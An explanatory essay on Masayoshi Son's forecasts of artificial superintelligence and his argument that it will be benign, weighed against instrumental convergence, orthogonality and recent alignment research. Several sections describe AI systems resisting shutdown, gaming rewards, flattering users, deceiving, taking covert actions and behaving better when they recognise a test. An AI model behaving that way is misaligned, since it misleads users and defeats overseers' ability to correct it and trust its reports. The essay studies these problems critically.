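# Masayoshi Son's claim that superintelligence will be benign toward humanity

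## Who Masayoshi Son is and what he has predicted since 2010

Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, believes that machines far more intelligent than any human will arrive soon and be good for humanity. He expects these machines to live with people as partners and to help protect humanity from disease, disaster and war. He has made versions of this claim publicly since 2010, and since 2017 he has moved his predicted date much earlier.

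Son started SoftBank in 1981 as a distributor of personal-computer software in Japan. He later took it into broadband, bought Vodafone's Japanese mobile business in 2006, and became the largest shareholder in the Chinese internet company Alibaba. In SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), the Japanese transcript of that year's shareholder meeting, he presents this history as a series of early bets on the next technology. Some of the bets failed. In SoftBank Group's *第43回定時株主総会* (2023), he told shareholders that his investment in the office-rental company WeWork was a stain on his life. SoftBank Group is now a holding company whose value lies in the shares it owns. These include shares in Arm, the British designer of the processors in almost every smartphone, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to Son (2026) in his June 2026 letter to investors, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become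 the No. 1 Platform Provider*.

Son sets out his views on AI mainly at two events, SoftBank's annual shareholder meeting each June and SoftBank World. The shareholder meeting has been his main regular appearance before investors since around 2022, when he handed the company's results briefings to his finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto. He chairs the meeting, speaks at length about the future, and then takes questions from the floor. Some of his plainest remarks about risk have come in those answers. SoftBank World is the company's largest event for enterprise customers, according to SoftBank's *How AGI Differs from Traditional AI* (2023). Son held a joint session there in July 2025 with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as SoftBank Group's *A Special Session with Masayoshi Son and Sam Altman* (2025) records. SoftBank's shareholders and customers both have reasons to welcome a hopeful forecast.

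Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond human intelligence, which Son puts at 10,000 times smarter than a person. Writers on the dangers of such systems usually distinguish misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could still be misused, so reassurance about one risk does not cover the other.

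### The forecasts

| When | What Son expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Transistors on a chip outnumber the cells of a human brain | 2018 |
| October 2015 | Computers with an IQ above 10,000 | about 2045 |
| February and October 2017 | Computers with an IQ of 10,000 | about 2047 |
| June 2023 | AI overtakes humans; later, 10,000 times the sum of all human wisdom | by 2033; "within several decades" |
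| October 2023 | AGI, at ten times the sum of all human intelligence; then ASI | by 2033; about 2043 |
| June 2024 | AGI, at one to ten times a human; then ASI, at 10,000 times | 2027 to 2029; about 2034 |
| June 2025 | SoftBank leads the ASI era (a business goal) | by 2035 |
| June 2026 | ASI | about 2028 |

*SoftBank Next 30-Year Vision* (Son, 2010), a slide presentation on the company's long-term plans, compares the number of transistors on a chip with the number of cells in a brain. Son gave the human brain about 30 billion cells, against 8 billion for a chimpanzee, a million for an insect and one for an amoeba. He likened the brain's synapses to binary switches and predicted that the transistor count would pass the human brain's cell count in 2018. He extended the same curve to 10<sup>20</sup> times the human count by 2100 and 10<sup>60</sup> times by 2300.

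By 2015 he was speaking of IQ instead. At a Tokyo event that October, he said he expected hardware a million times more powerful than the brain within 30 years, and machines with an IQ above 10,000, according to the technology site Ubergizmo. He conceded that computing power does not translate directly into intelligence, but thought the software would probably improve too. He repeated the IQ figure in Barcelona in February 2017, at the mobile industry's annual congress, and said this growth was why he had bought Arm, according to The Japan Times. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported a different figure from the same speech, 1,000 times the average human IQ of 100, which would be 100,000. In Riyadh in October 2017 he again predicted an IQ of 10,000, and Futurism's *SoftBank CEO Promises “Super Artificial Intelligences” With IQ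 of 10,000* gives his date as 2047.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Son's forecasts grew bolder and more frequent. At the June 2023 meeting he told shareholders that AI would overtake people within ten years and, within several decades, reach at least 10,000 times the combined wisdom of the human race. He based the larger figure on an extrapolation from Arm's plans for future chips, a method still close to the one he used in 2010. In October, at SoftBank World, he said AGI would come within ten years and would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined, according to a Reuters report carried by CNN (2023). A longer extract of that report, in Slashdot's *SoftBank CEO Says AGI Will Come Within 10 Years* (2023), adds his forecast of ASI in 20 years. Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) reports that he expected the "ten times humanity"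 stage as early as 2030.

Son gave the fullest version of his prediction at the June 2024 meeting. He expected AGI in three to five years and ASI in about ten. He said that human geniuses have driven progress by stimulating one another, and that AGI systems will do the same, only faster. He expected them to link up like the nerve cells of a brain until the whole is 10,000 times smarter than any person. Robots would then serve as its hands and feet. He told the meeting that achieving this was the purpose of SoftBank and of his own life. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying, "This is what I was born to do, to realize ASI."

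At the 2025 meeting, Son said that SoftBank wanted to lead the ASI era within ten years (Tomás, 2025, *SoftBank aims to lead artificial super intelligence era*). This company target doesn't specify when ASI will arrive.

### Two years or a decade

Accounts conflict on when Son said in mid-2026 that ASI would arrive. *Masayoshi Son on AI impact*, a page on CEOInterviews, a site that collects executives' remarks, reports that he predicted ASI within two years. Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) reports that he stressed achieving it "in the next decade" at the shareholder meeting on 24 June.

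Son did make the two-year forecast, in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC that Quartz (2026) reported in June: "Now, I say it's coming in the next two years." He based it on OpenAI's engineers telling him that a model was designing a future model. He argued that human engineers cannot keep up once each model builds the next. OpenAI declined to discuss unreleased models, but pointed out that it had already used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to debug that model's own training.

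The decade looks like a misreading of how long he plans to keep running the company. Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son* quotes the meeting's transcript at length. In the passages on ASI, he says he wants to "pursue" it in his seventies and promises that it "will be coming", but he gives no year. Jiji Press's *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026) makes clear that the ten or fifteen years he mentioned that day refer to his time in charge. His letter of the same date gives no arrival date for ASI either. The two statements are also compatible, because Son turns 70 in August 2027 and an ASI that arrived in mid-2028 would fall within his seventies.

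In 2017 Son's forecast was for 2047, 30 years ahead. In 2024 it was for 2034, ten years ahead, and by June 2026 it was for 2028. The date moved 13 years earlier between 2017 and 2024, and another six years earlier in the two years after that. Shortening a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes, and the evidence changed a great deal after 2022, but two things make the shift hard to read as a simple revision.

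Son kept changing what he was forecasting. In October 2023 he defined AGI as ten times the intelligence of everyone alive. Eight months later he defined it as one to ten times the intelligence of a single person, and ASI as 10,000 times that of one genius. In June 2023 he had applied the same figure of 10,000 to the wisdom of the whole species. If intelligence could be added up across eight billion people, the 2023 version of AGI would be eight million times more intelligent than the 2024 version of ASI. Some of the years he took off the forecast may only reflect a less demanding definition.

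Son also has a habit of saying afterwards that he had privately expected something sooner. He told the 2024 meeting that his public forecast of AGI "within ten years" had been deliberately modest. He told CNBC in 2026 that when he gave ten years for ASI, he had been thinking of four. Four years from 2024 is 2028, his new date, so by this account he never changed his mind. Yet in SoftBank Group's 2024 transcript he says he believes in the ten years from the bottom of his heart. His predictions can fairly be judged only by the dates he gave in public.

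### What has come true

Son's forecast that a chip would have 30 billion transistors by 2018 was off by a year or two, which is respectable for an eight-year projection. His slides began with a processor of 3 billion transistors in 2010 and assumed a millionfold increase in 30 years, or tenfold every five years. At that rate a chip would have had 30 billion by 2015, so choosing 2018 left him some room. But Nvidia's V100, among the largest processors on sale in 2018, had about 21 billion transistors, and its successor, the A100 of 2020, had 54 billion. His figure for the number of neurons in the brain was less accurate, since the usual estimate is now about 86 billion. Even a correct forecast would have been weak evidence about machine intelligence, because a neuron has thousands of connections to other neurons and does far more than switch on and off.

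His predictions about exams were more accurate. In June 2023, after GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, Son expected AI to reach the top 1% in every subject soon and first place in all of them within a few years. Ordinary university and professional exams are no longer a serious test for the leading models.

The dates he forecast for AGI have not yet arrived, and the earliest of those he gave in 2024 is 2027. By his own standard, progress may already be ahead of his forecast, since CEOInterviews reports him saying that ChatGPT has passed AGI on many subjects.

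The forecasts about superintelligence itself cannot be scored, because nobody has defined the measure. An IQ test ranks people against other people, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 10,000 would lie 660 standard deviations above the average, which no test could measure, and there is no test at all for "ten thousand times smarter". Son acknowledged at a 2024 meeting that he had picked the number himself, and that 100 times would do just as well, since people could not compete with either. The results he promised are easier to check, because statisticians will be able to look them up. He told the same meeting that self-driving cars should cut accidents to one ten-thousandth, and that he wanted an end to deaths from cancer. *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward* (Ono, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he predicted AI-related industries would make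 up about a fifth of the world economy in 2040.

### How he spoke of danger

Son is generally optimistic, but his tone has varied. In 2010 he called "symbiosis between humankind and computer" SoftBank's biggest theme, and showed a slide about riots by people who feared machines during the Industrial Revolution. In 2015 he said that robots would be "friendly" and that nobody should fear them. Ubergizmo added that this depends on how people build them.

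In Barcelona in 2017, someone asked him whether the rise of the computer could endanger humankind. He answered that AI would be "our partner" and named only one danger: "If we misuse it, it will be a risk." In Riyadh eight months later, he was more playful. He said the robots of 2047 might laugh at us but would "stay cute", and that at least some people would still have the better imagination, "so, it's not the end". This reassurance is hard to square with his forecast of an IQ of 10,000, because it depends on the machines remaining worse than some people at something important.

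Son was most worried in June 2023. When a shareholder asked about calls to halt AI development, he replied that superintelligence in the wrong hands could have consequences more frightening than the atomic bomb. He backed regulation, comparing it to speed limits and traffic lights. Another shareholder raised the film *The Terminator*, in which machines make war on people. Son said this risk, which is one of misalignment, existed, and that rules and early effort by engineers could prevent it. By October, when he asked his audience at SoftBank World whether they wanted to be goldfish, he was focused on a different danger, being left behind.

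By June 2024, a year after the *Terminator* question, Son thought ASI was closer, about ten years away, but he expressed much less concern about it. When a shareholder asked at that month's meeting whether ASI could rid the world of war, he said yes. He said many people feared that AGI or ASI would wipe out humanity, but he thought the opposite was more likely and was more afraid of a few people with nuclear weapons.

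In his June 2026 letter, Son calls ASI "a tool, a colleague, and a partner in our evolution" and promises that humanity will be richer and happier if people use it in the right way. He set the same condition in Barcelona nine years earlier.

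## The goldfish comparison and the argument that AI has no reason to harm us

In his best-known reassurance, Son compares people to pet goldfish. He says superintelligent machines will be as far above us in intelligence as we are above goldfish, and will have no reason to hurt us because they do not eat protein. He took 15 years to arrive at this version of the comparison, and its meaning changed during that time.

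### From amoebas to goldfish

In 2010 Son used an amoeba for the comparison instead of a goldfish. He told an audience in Tokyo that a human has 30 billion times as many brain cells as an amoeba, and that within 100 years computers would be further ahead of people than that. "We'll be less than amebas," he said, in the translation that Quartz published. He put the gap between humans and insects at about 30,000 times, called it tiny, and remarked that we look down on both creatures. He based his hope on what people would choose to build, not on how they treat amoebas. He wanted machines that would live alongside people and make them happier, rather than "extra-intelligent computers that mechanically achieve their goals".

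Son introduced the goldfish comparison at SoftBank World in October 2023. English-language reports mostly treated it as an insult to people who avoid AI. Business Insider's *Softbank chief says that those who don't adopt AI are 'goldfish'* (2023) describes a slide showing a fish in a bowl and the question "Do you want to be a goldfish?" The Japanese wording shows that Son used the image in two ways. Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a Tokyo ward's handout on entrepreneurs, quotes the speech at length. Son began by asking whether anyone could teach a goldfish the letters "abc". Later he said that a 10,000-fold gap is the gap between a human and a goldfish, while a tenfold gap would be more like that between a human and a monkey. He asked only at the end whether his listeners would use AI or become goldfish left behind by the times, and he called on Japan to wake up.

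These two uses conflict. If the goldfish illustrates the gap between humans and ASI, everyone is a goldfish, including people who use AI all day. If it represents people who refuse AI, anyone can avoid being one by adopting it, which was a convenient message for a company selling AI services to the businesses in the hall. Two years later, in Seoul, Son no longer offered AI adoption as a way to avoid being a goldfish.

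### The meeting in Seoul

Son met the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, at the presidential office on 5 December 2025. Lee wanted advice on making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. He said he hoped every citizen would have basic access to AI, as they do to water and sewage systems. Son had been advising Korean presidents since 1998, when he urged Kim Dae-jung to build high-speed internet, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets with Chairman Masayoshi Son on December 5*. This time his advice was "ASI, ASI, ASI", and he told Lee to ask when ASI would come rather than when AGI would.

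Son then said that the human brain is 10,000 times ahead of a goldfish's, and that in future "we will become fish" while AI takes the place of humans. AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025) reports that he then told the president "Don't worry" and compared the relationship to the one between people and their pets. He said owners try to keep their animals happy and "to live in peace with them". He added that people do not need to eat their pets, and that ASI would not need to eat people either, because "ASI does not eat protein".

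Lee laughed and said he was "a bit concerned now". He asked whether an ASI could win the Nobel Prize in Literature, which the South Korean novelist Han Kang had won the year before. Lee said he did not think that would be desirable, but Son said he thought it would happen. According to Financial News' *Masayoshi Son* (2025), Lee had already conceded that an ASI could win the scientific prizes, but the idea of one winning the literature prize troubled him.

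Son had already made the protein argument in Tokyo in February 2025, with Sam Altman beside him, so it was not a slip when he repeated it in front of a head of state.

Son made a more consequential remark at the same meeting. Yang, Jin and Lee, reporting for Reuters that day, wrote that he wanted people to give up the idea of controlling, teaching or managing AI and think instead about living with it in harmony. The Asia Business Daily quotes him directly saying much the same, in a machine-assisted translation. Two independent newsrooms therefore support the substance of the remark, though its exact wording is uncertain.

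The remark is hard to reconcile with what Son tells investors. In SoftBank Group's *Message from Chairman & CEO* he writes that he does not believe ASI will replace humans, and that it must operate in harmony with human reason and morality. He also calls it a tool, which implies that people would control it, and a goldfish has no control over its owner. According to SoftBank Group's transcript of a June 2024 meeting, he had described a different relationship there, telling a 22-year-old shareholder that each person would have several ASIs as partners, mentors and teachers.

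### The number 10,000

Son's ratio is about right as a count of neurons. In 2009, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues reported an average of about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, based on counting cell nuclei in samples of dissolved brain tissue. An adult zebrafish, a small relative of the goldfish, has an estimated 10 million or so brain cells, which gives a ratio of about 8,600 to 1. A goldfish has a bigger brain and probably more neurons, so its ratio may be much lower.

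But neuron counts do not measure intelligence. Herculano-Houzel's group used the same method on an African elephant in 2014 and found 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure. About 98% of them were in the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion, against about 16 billion in a human. Counting only cortical neurons does not solve the problem, because other researchers have estimated 37 billion in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale. Honeybees have fewer than a million neurons, yet experimenters have trained them to tell "same" from "different". How the cells connect and what the animal has learned matter a great deal.

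Son acknowledged at SoftBank World in 2023 that intelligence depends on both learning and hardware, meaning the number of neurons. By the Seoul meeting, he had dropped learning from his explanation. Financial News quotes him as saying that the coming gap was "not a matter of training or experience" and came from a change in the hardware itself.

The goldfish comparison also fits only one of Son's shifting definitions of ASI, that it is 10,000 times as intelligent as a single human. In the 2023 speech he defined it as 10,000 times as intelligent as all humanity combined. That would make it 80 trillion times as intelligent as one person, a far larger gap than the 30 billion times he had once put between a human and an amoeba.

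His older forecast of an IQ of 10,000 has a different flaw, because an IQ score is a rank converted into a number. A score of 130 means only that someone did better than about 98% of people. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, the highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A score of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the average, and on that curve it would occur once in a population whose size is a number with more than 94,000 digits. The scale also has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 200 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 100.

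A shareholder asked Son in writing at the June 2024 meeting for the logic behind the 10,000 figure, pointing out that computers already exceed it in calculating speed, according to SoftBank Group's list of submitted questions. Son answered five online questions that day, but not this one.

None of this rules out machines surpassing people by a wide margin. Son's argument that superintelligence will be benign doesn't depend on the number, because it is about motives.

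### Does harm come only from need?

Son assumes that a stronger creature harms a weaker one only to get something it needs, such as food. He concludes that an ASI will not harm people because it will not need to eat them. He adds that the stronger party tends to keep the weaker one as a contented pet. He is right that machines do not eat, but the rest of his argument is much weaker.

An agent may want things other than food from another agent, or from the place where the other lives. Researchers on AI risk had worked out the general case long before Son mentioned protein. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a machine built only to play chess, if it were capable enough to plan, would resist being switched off because it could not win games while off. He argued that it would also try to acquire more computing power to play better. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick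 Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

The reasoning starts from an agent that has a goal and is good at choosing actions that achieve it. For most goals, the agent does better if it keeps running and has more energy, materials and computing power. It therefore has a reason to secure these things unless its goals or circumstances give it a reason not to. People use the same energy, land and materials, and can also switch machines off. This can lead to conflict even if the agent has no desire to eat people and does not dislike them.

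A small calculation shows why the particular goal matters so little. Suppose a machine can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among nine others. If its goal assigns each of the ten outcomes a value at random, shutdown will be the best outcome one time in ten, so nine out of ten such goals favour staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proved more general results of this kind.

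Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in a 2008 essay that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this is a weak threat, because human bodies would be a poor source of raw material. All the people on Earth together weigh around 400 million tonnes, about a twentieth of the coal mined in a year. The danger is greater for the things people depend on. A machine that covered farmland with solar panels, or heated the atmosphere with its computers, could kill a great many people without using their atoms.

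### How people treat fish

Humans' treatment of fish, the animals in Son's comparison, is well documented. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke (2024) estimated that people caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019. Fish farms killed roughly another 100 billion in 2019. The trade in ornamental fish is commonly estimated at a little over a billion a year, so people catch a thousand or more wild fish for every ornamental fish sold.

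Son could fairly reply that people catch those fish to eat them or to feed other animals, a motive a machine would lack. But people also kill fish they have no use for. A 2019 study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that fishing boats throw back about 9 million tonnes of unwanted catch each year, much of it dead or dying.

Habitat loss is the closer parallel, because hardly anyone who causes it is hostile to the species they displace. The Chinese paddlefish, which could grow to several metres long, lived in the Yangtze and swam upstream to spawn. In 1981 the Gezhouba dam, built to generate electricity, cut its route. Overfishing had already reduced its numbers, and biologists concluded in 2020 that the species had died out, probably between 2005 and 2010. The international scientific panel on biodiversity, IPBES, estimated in 2019 that about a million animal and plant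 species are at risk of extinction. It ranked changes in land and sea use as the most damaging cause on land and in fresh water, ahead of hunting and fishing.

Pets do better, but a pet's life is a strange thing to promise people. Owners decide where a pet lives, whether it breeds and often when it dies. Breeders have given some goldfish protruding eyes that impair their sight, because buyers like the look. American animal shelters put down about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024. Many pets live comfortably, and a superintelligent owner might be far more attentive than a human one, but the owner would still decide what counts as comfort, and the pet couldn't challenge that decision.

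The pet comparison also undermines the protein argument. People keep pets because they get something from them, such as company, amusement or the pleasure of looking after them. If an ASI needs nothing from people, it has no more reason to look after them than to eat them. Son must suppose that machines will want people around for some other reason, which the protein argument doesn't provide. He also argues that greater intelligence brings greater kindness, but that claim has to be judged separately.

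### What can be said for Son

Son could have given some better replies than the one he gave. A machine might use very little that people need, either because a few data centres would be enough to meet its goal or because it could find most of its resources away from Earth. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so machines that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving ours alone.

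Yudkowsky answered this in a 2024 essay, again without reference to Son. He pointed out that the same fraction of a 170-billion-dollar fortune is about 77 dollars, and that billionaires do not hand 77 dollars to everyone who asks, because even a small favour needs a motive. Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, has argued in online debates that the motive could be very small. A machine that cared about people even slightly might spare them, because doing so would take so little of its resources. The disagreement is therefore about whether machines will care about people at all.

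Trade is another possible motive. In the standard economic theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 1,000 designs or carry out 100 repairs, while a person can produce one design or carry out one repair. For each repair, the machine gives up ten designs it could have made, while the person gives up only one. If they trade at five designs per repair, both gain.

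But the gain is limited, because the machine will never give more than ten designs, or 36 seconds of its own time, for a repair. The theory doesn't guarantee that this will buy a person enough food or land to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million early in the twentieth century to about 3 million by 1960, after engines made their work worth less than the cost of keeping them. The theory also assumes that neither side can take what it wants by force.

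Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, makes a stronger case for trade in *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023). She argues that ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning pipes or inspecting places too small for us to reach, but we do not hire them because we cannot explain the job or agree on a price. People can talk to machines, make agreements with them and complain when the machines break those agreements. In this respect we are much better placed than Son's goldfish, so his comparison understates his own case.

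Instrumental convergence is also a tendency with exceptions, as its proponents have said. Omohundro described his drives as present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The calculation about shutdown was based on random goals, but developers do not choose a machine's goals at random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined what random desires would imply for a rational agent. He found some bias towards preserving one's own desires and keeping options open, but none towards several of the other means on Bostrom's list. He concluded that instrumental convergence gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Whether today's models show such tendencies is a separate, empirical question.

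These objections weaken the case for expecting disaster, but they do not restore Son's argument, because we cannot infer a machine's goals from what it eats. The most hopeful difference between people and goldfish is that people are making these machines, whereas goldfish had no part in making us. People can try to give the machines goals that leave room for human life, test whether they have succeeded, and make corrections if they have not. That work is largely controlling, teaching and managing AI, which Son told Lee it was time to move beyond.

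## The argument that a wiser machine will be kinder

Son has a better argument than the one about protein, and he has been making it for longer. He thinks a superintelligent machine can also be far kinder than we are, and that it would treat people well because it cared about them.

### Emotion as the goal

The idea goes back to Son's 2010 presentation, where he called symbiosis between people and computers SoftBank's biggest theme. According to SoftBank's written account of the talk, he believed the brain uses knowledge as its data and wisdom as its algorithm to pursue goals supplied by emotion. He expected a "brain computer" to gather its own data and write its own algorithms, which left open where its goals would come from.

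He arranged the emotions in a pyramid, with physical wants such as food and sleep at the bottom, then sociability, then self-fulfilment, and love at the top because it restrains the rest. The psychologist Abraham Maslow's 1943 hierarchy of needs was similar, but had love in the middle and self-fulfilment at the top. Son predicted that the biggest debate in history would be over whether to let computers have emotions, and he was in favour. He believed that the higher emotions, such as kindness and love, would "actually lead to control", as love controls appetite in people, though many people would expect emotions to make a machine harder to control.

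One of Son's slides describes a car with AI that "learned to crush into the driving course to drive faster", where "crush" is presumably a slip for "crash". The next slide shows cloned sheep, a common example at the time of science going too far. SoftBank's written account keeps the sheep but leaves out the car, so Son's exact point is uncertain. The car comes just after the symbiosis theme and just before the diagram that pairs emotion with goals, so he probably meant it as an example of the machines he hoped to avoid, which "mechanically achieve their goals", in Quartz's translation.

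Researchers now call this behaviour specification gaming, which means satisfying a stated goal literally but in a way that defeats its purpose. Suppose a programmer wants a car to drive well and scores it on lap time alone. Braking for a bend adds two seconds to the lap, while scraping round against the barrier adds one. Damage does not affect the score, so a program that learns by trial and error will settle on scraping.

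Florian Fuchs and colleagues had almost exactly this problem in 2021, when they trained a program to play the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport*. When they rewarded it only for progress along the track, it ground along the walls in sharp bends instead of braking. They fixed this by adding a penalty for touching a wall, proportional to the square of the car's speed. The program went on to beat the best human times.

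That repair worked because the engineers could see what the car was doing wrong and write a rule against it. Son wanted something more general. A car that cared about its passengers would not need a separate penalty for every way of hurting them. This was a perceptive idea for a telecoms executive in 2010, but it doesn't solve the problem. Developers cannot score love or happiness directly, so they have to reward some visible sign of it, and a program can learn to produce that sign without the feeling.

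OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company concluded that one likely cause was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to responses that pleased them, so the reward trained the model to please them.

### What Son means by wisdom

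Son's letters to investors show how his view developed. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) urged readers to ask what purpose ASI should serve. His answer was to end the grief caused by disease, accidents and earthquakes. He mentioned no danger from the machine itself. He wrote that AGI would change little as long as it stayed "within the norms and boundaries of humans", but that ASI would be completely different. By that November, he was describing AI as a future "super wisdom" for the happiness of humanity, according to Streetbeat's *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son* (2024).

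Son acknowledged the danger a year later, in a letter that SoftBank published in 2025. He wrote that people could not trust superintelligence unless it had compassion and kindness, and that an AI that surpassed people without empathy "could pose significant risks". He then dismissed the worry: "I do not, however, believe AI is that foolish." His reason was that AI was "created and nurtured by humanity" and should live alongside people as a partner.

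Son mixes three claims in that passage. He says that people should make AI kind, which hardly anyone disputes. He suggests that they will succeed, because they created AI and it has learned from them. And by calling an uncaring AI "foolish", he implies that kindness comes with intelligence. This last claim conflicts with his statement a few lines earlier that speed and processing power may produce raw intelligence but not the deeper quality that matters.

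In his 2026 letter, Son mostly describes what ought to happen. He writes that ASI "cannot just be high intelligence" and must be guided by wisdom. He also says people must use it in the right way, but that concerns misuse more than the machine's character. He gives no reason to expect that anyone will meet these requirements.

Son has also changed what he means by "wisdom" since 2010. In his original scheme, wisdom was the algorithm, a tool for achieving whatever goals came from the emotions, so a wiser machine with bad goals would have been better at achieving them. In 2026 he defines wisdom as what keeps intelligence in line with morality, so his claim that a wise machine will be good follows only from his definition.

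He gave his fullest recent account in October 2026, on a podcast by the American investment firm Blackstone. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese report of the conversation, *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, the host pointed out that OpenAI itself had said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed. Son opposed slowing down. He said that developers must teach AI agents which acts are bad and make them kind-hearted, and that the agents would then be smarter and would not act foolishly or immorally. He also predicted that machines would be happier when people were happier. In the terms of his 2010 theory, that gives the machine a goal, but he did not explain how engineers would install this goal or check that they had succeeded.

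### Does intelligence bring kindness?

The best-known objection to the idea that a wiser machine will be kinder is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in the 2012 article that also described instrumental convergence. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could use that skill to cure cancer or to count grains of sand. Learning more about the world would help it do either better, but would not by itself make it switch goals.

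Some philosophers believe that there are moral truths, and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Bostrom replied that his thesis could hold even if they are right, because a machine might be very good at planning yet lack whatever ability is needed to understand morality fully. It might also understand what people mean by cruelty without being moved to avoid it.

The thesis is about what is possible, however, and Son needs only a tendency for smarter minds to be kinder. There is some evidence of one in humans. In a 2008 paper, the economist Garett Jones compared prisoner's dilemma experiments that American universities had run over several decades. In this game, each player can cooperate with a partner or betray them. Jones found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average score in the SAT, an admissions test.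 The students played repeatedly with the same partner.

Repeating the game can make cooperation the better strategy. Suppose two players each earn 3 points a round by cooperating and 1 by betraying each other, while a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns 5. Betrayal gains 2 points once, but if the partner then refuses to cooperate again, the betrayer loses 2 points in every later round. Cooperation therefore earns at least as much on average whenever the chance of another round is at least a half, and a clever player is more likely to notice this. But the calculation depends on the partner being able to retaliate. A goldfish can't, so an equally clever player would betray it. Intelligence of this kind makes people better at seeing their own interests, which often include getting on with their equals.

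The philosopher Steve Petersen made a case closer to Son's in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017). He started from a point Bostrom accepts, that nobody can write out a complicated goal in full beforehand. Even a machine told to make paperclips would have to work out how many to make, for how long, and what counts as a paperclip. Petersen argued that it would do this by looking for the most coherent set of aims. He also argued that a superintelligence would see that no sharp line separates its own aims, which change over time, from those of others. It would then have reason to take other agents' aims into account, beginning with those of its makers. He concluded that such reasoning could be ethical by nature.

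This is the best argument for Son's view, but coherence does not reliably lead to kindness. A slaveholder could make his beliefs more consistent either by freeing his slaves or by giving up the idea that people have rights. The outcome depends largely on the reasoner's starting beliefs. The argument also assumes that the machine is still uncertain about its goals, but training might leave it with a crude goal that it pursues without doubt.

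In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon also challenged the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence is compatible with any goal. They argued that the case for AI catastrophe is invalid because it uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will outsmart people at everything requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals and reject them. But the orthogonality thesis requires a narrower, instrumental intelligence that takes its goals as given.

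A machine with general intelligence could question its goals, as Müller and Cannon argue, and still keep a strange one, because it would judge that goal by values it already had. In the same way, a parent can understand that evolution produced her love for her children, think it over carefully, and go on loving them. Müller and Cannon's argument weakens one case for predicting disaster without giving any reason to expect a machine to be kind. They also accepted that purely instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

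### What developers have managed to build in

If intelligence does not produce kindness by itself, Son's reassurance depends on developers making the machine kind. His remark about nurture is partly true. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further to be helpful and honest. Results so far show that this training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, for better and for worse.

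Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) how easily training can make a model misaligned. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. When the researchers used similar insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the code and generalised from that to its behaviour as a whole.

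The finding is also somewhat encouraging for Son's claim, because if bad character can spread from narrow training, good character might too. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in June 2025 that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour in models that had gone wrong in this way.

Developers have also measured improvements from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported signs of deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor o3, in conversations chosen to resemble real use. That September, Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained o3 to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, fell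 from 13% to 0.4%.

These large falls are the best evidence that developers can do what Son expects of them. However, some of the second improvement may disappear in ordinary use. Schoen and colleagues found that the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, and that models behaved better when they recognised this.

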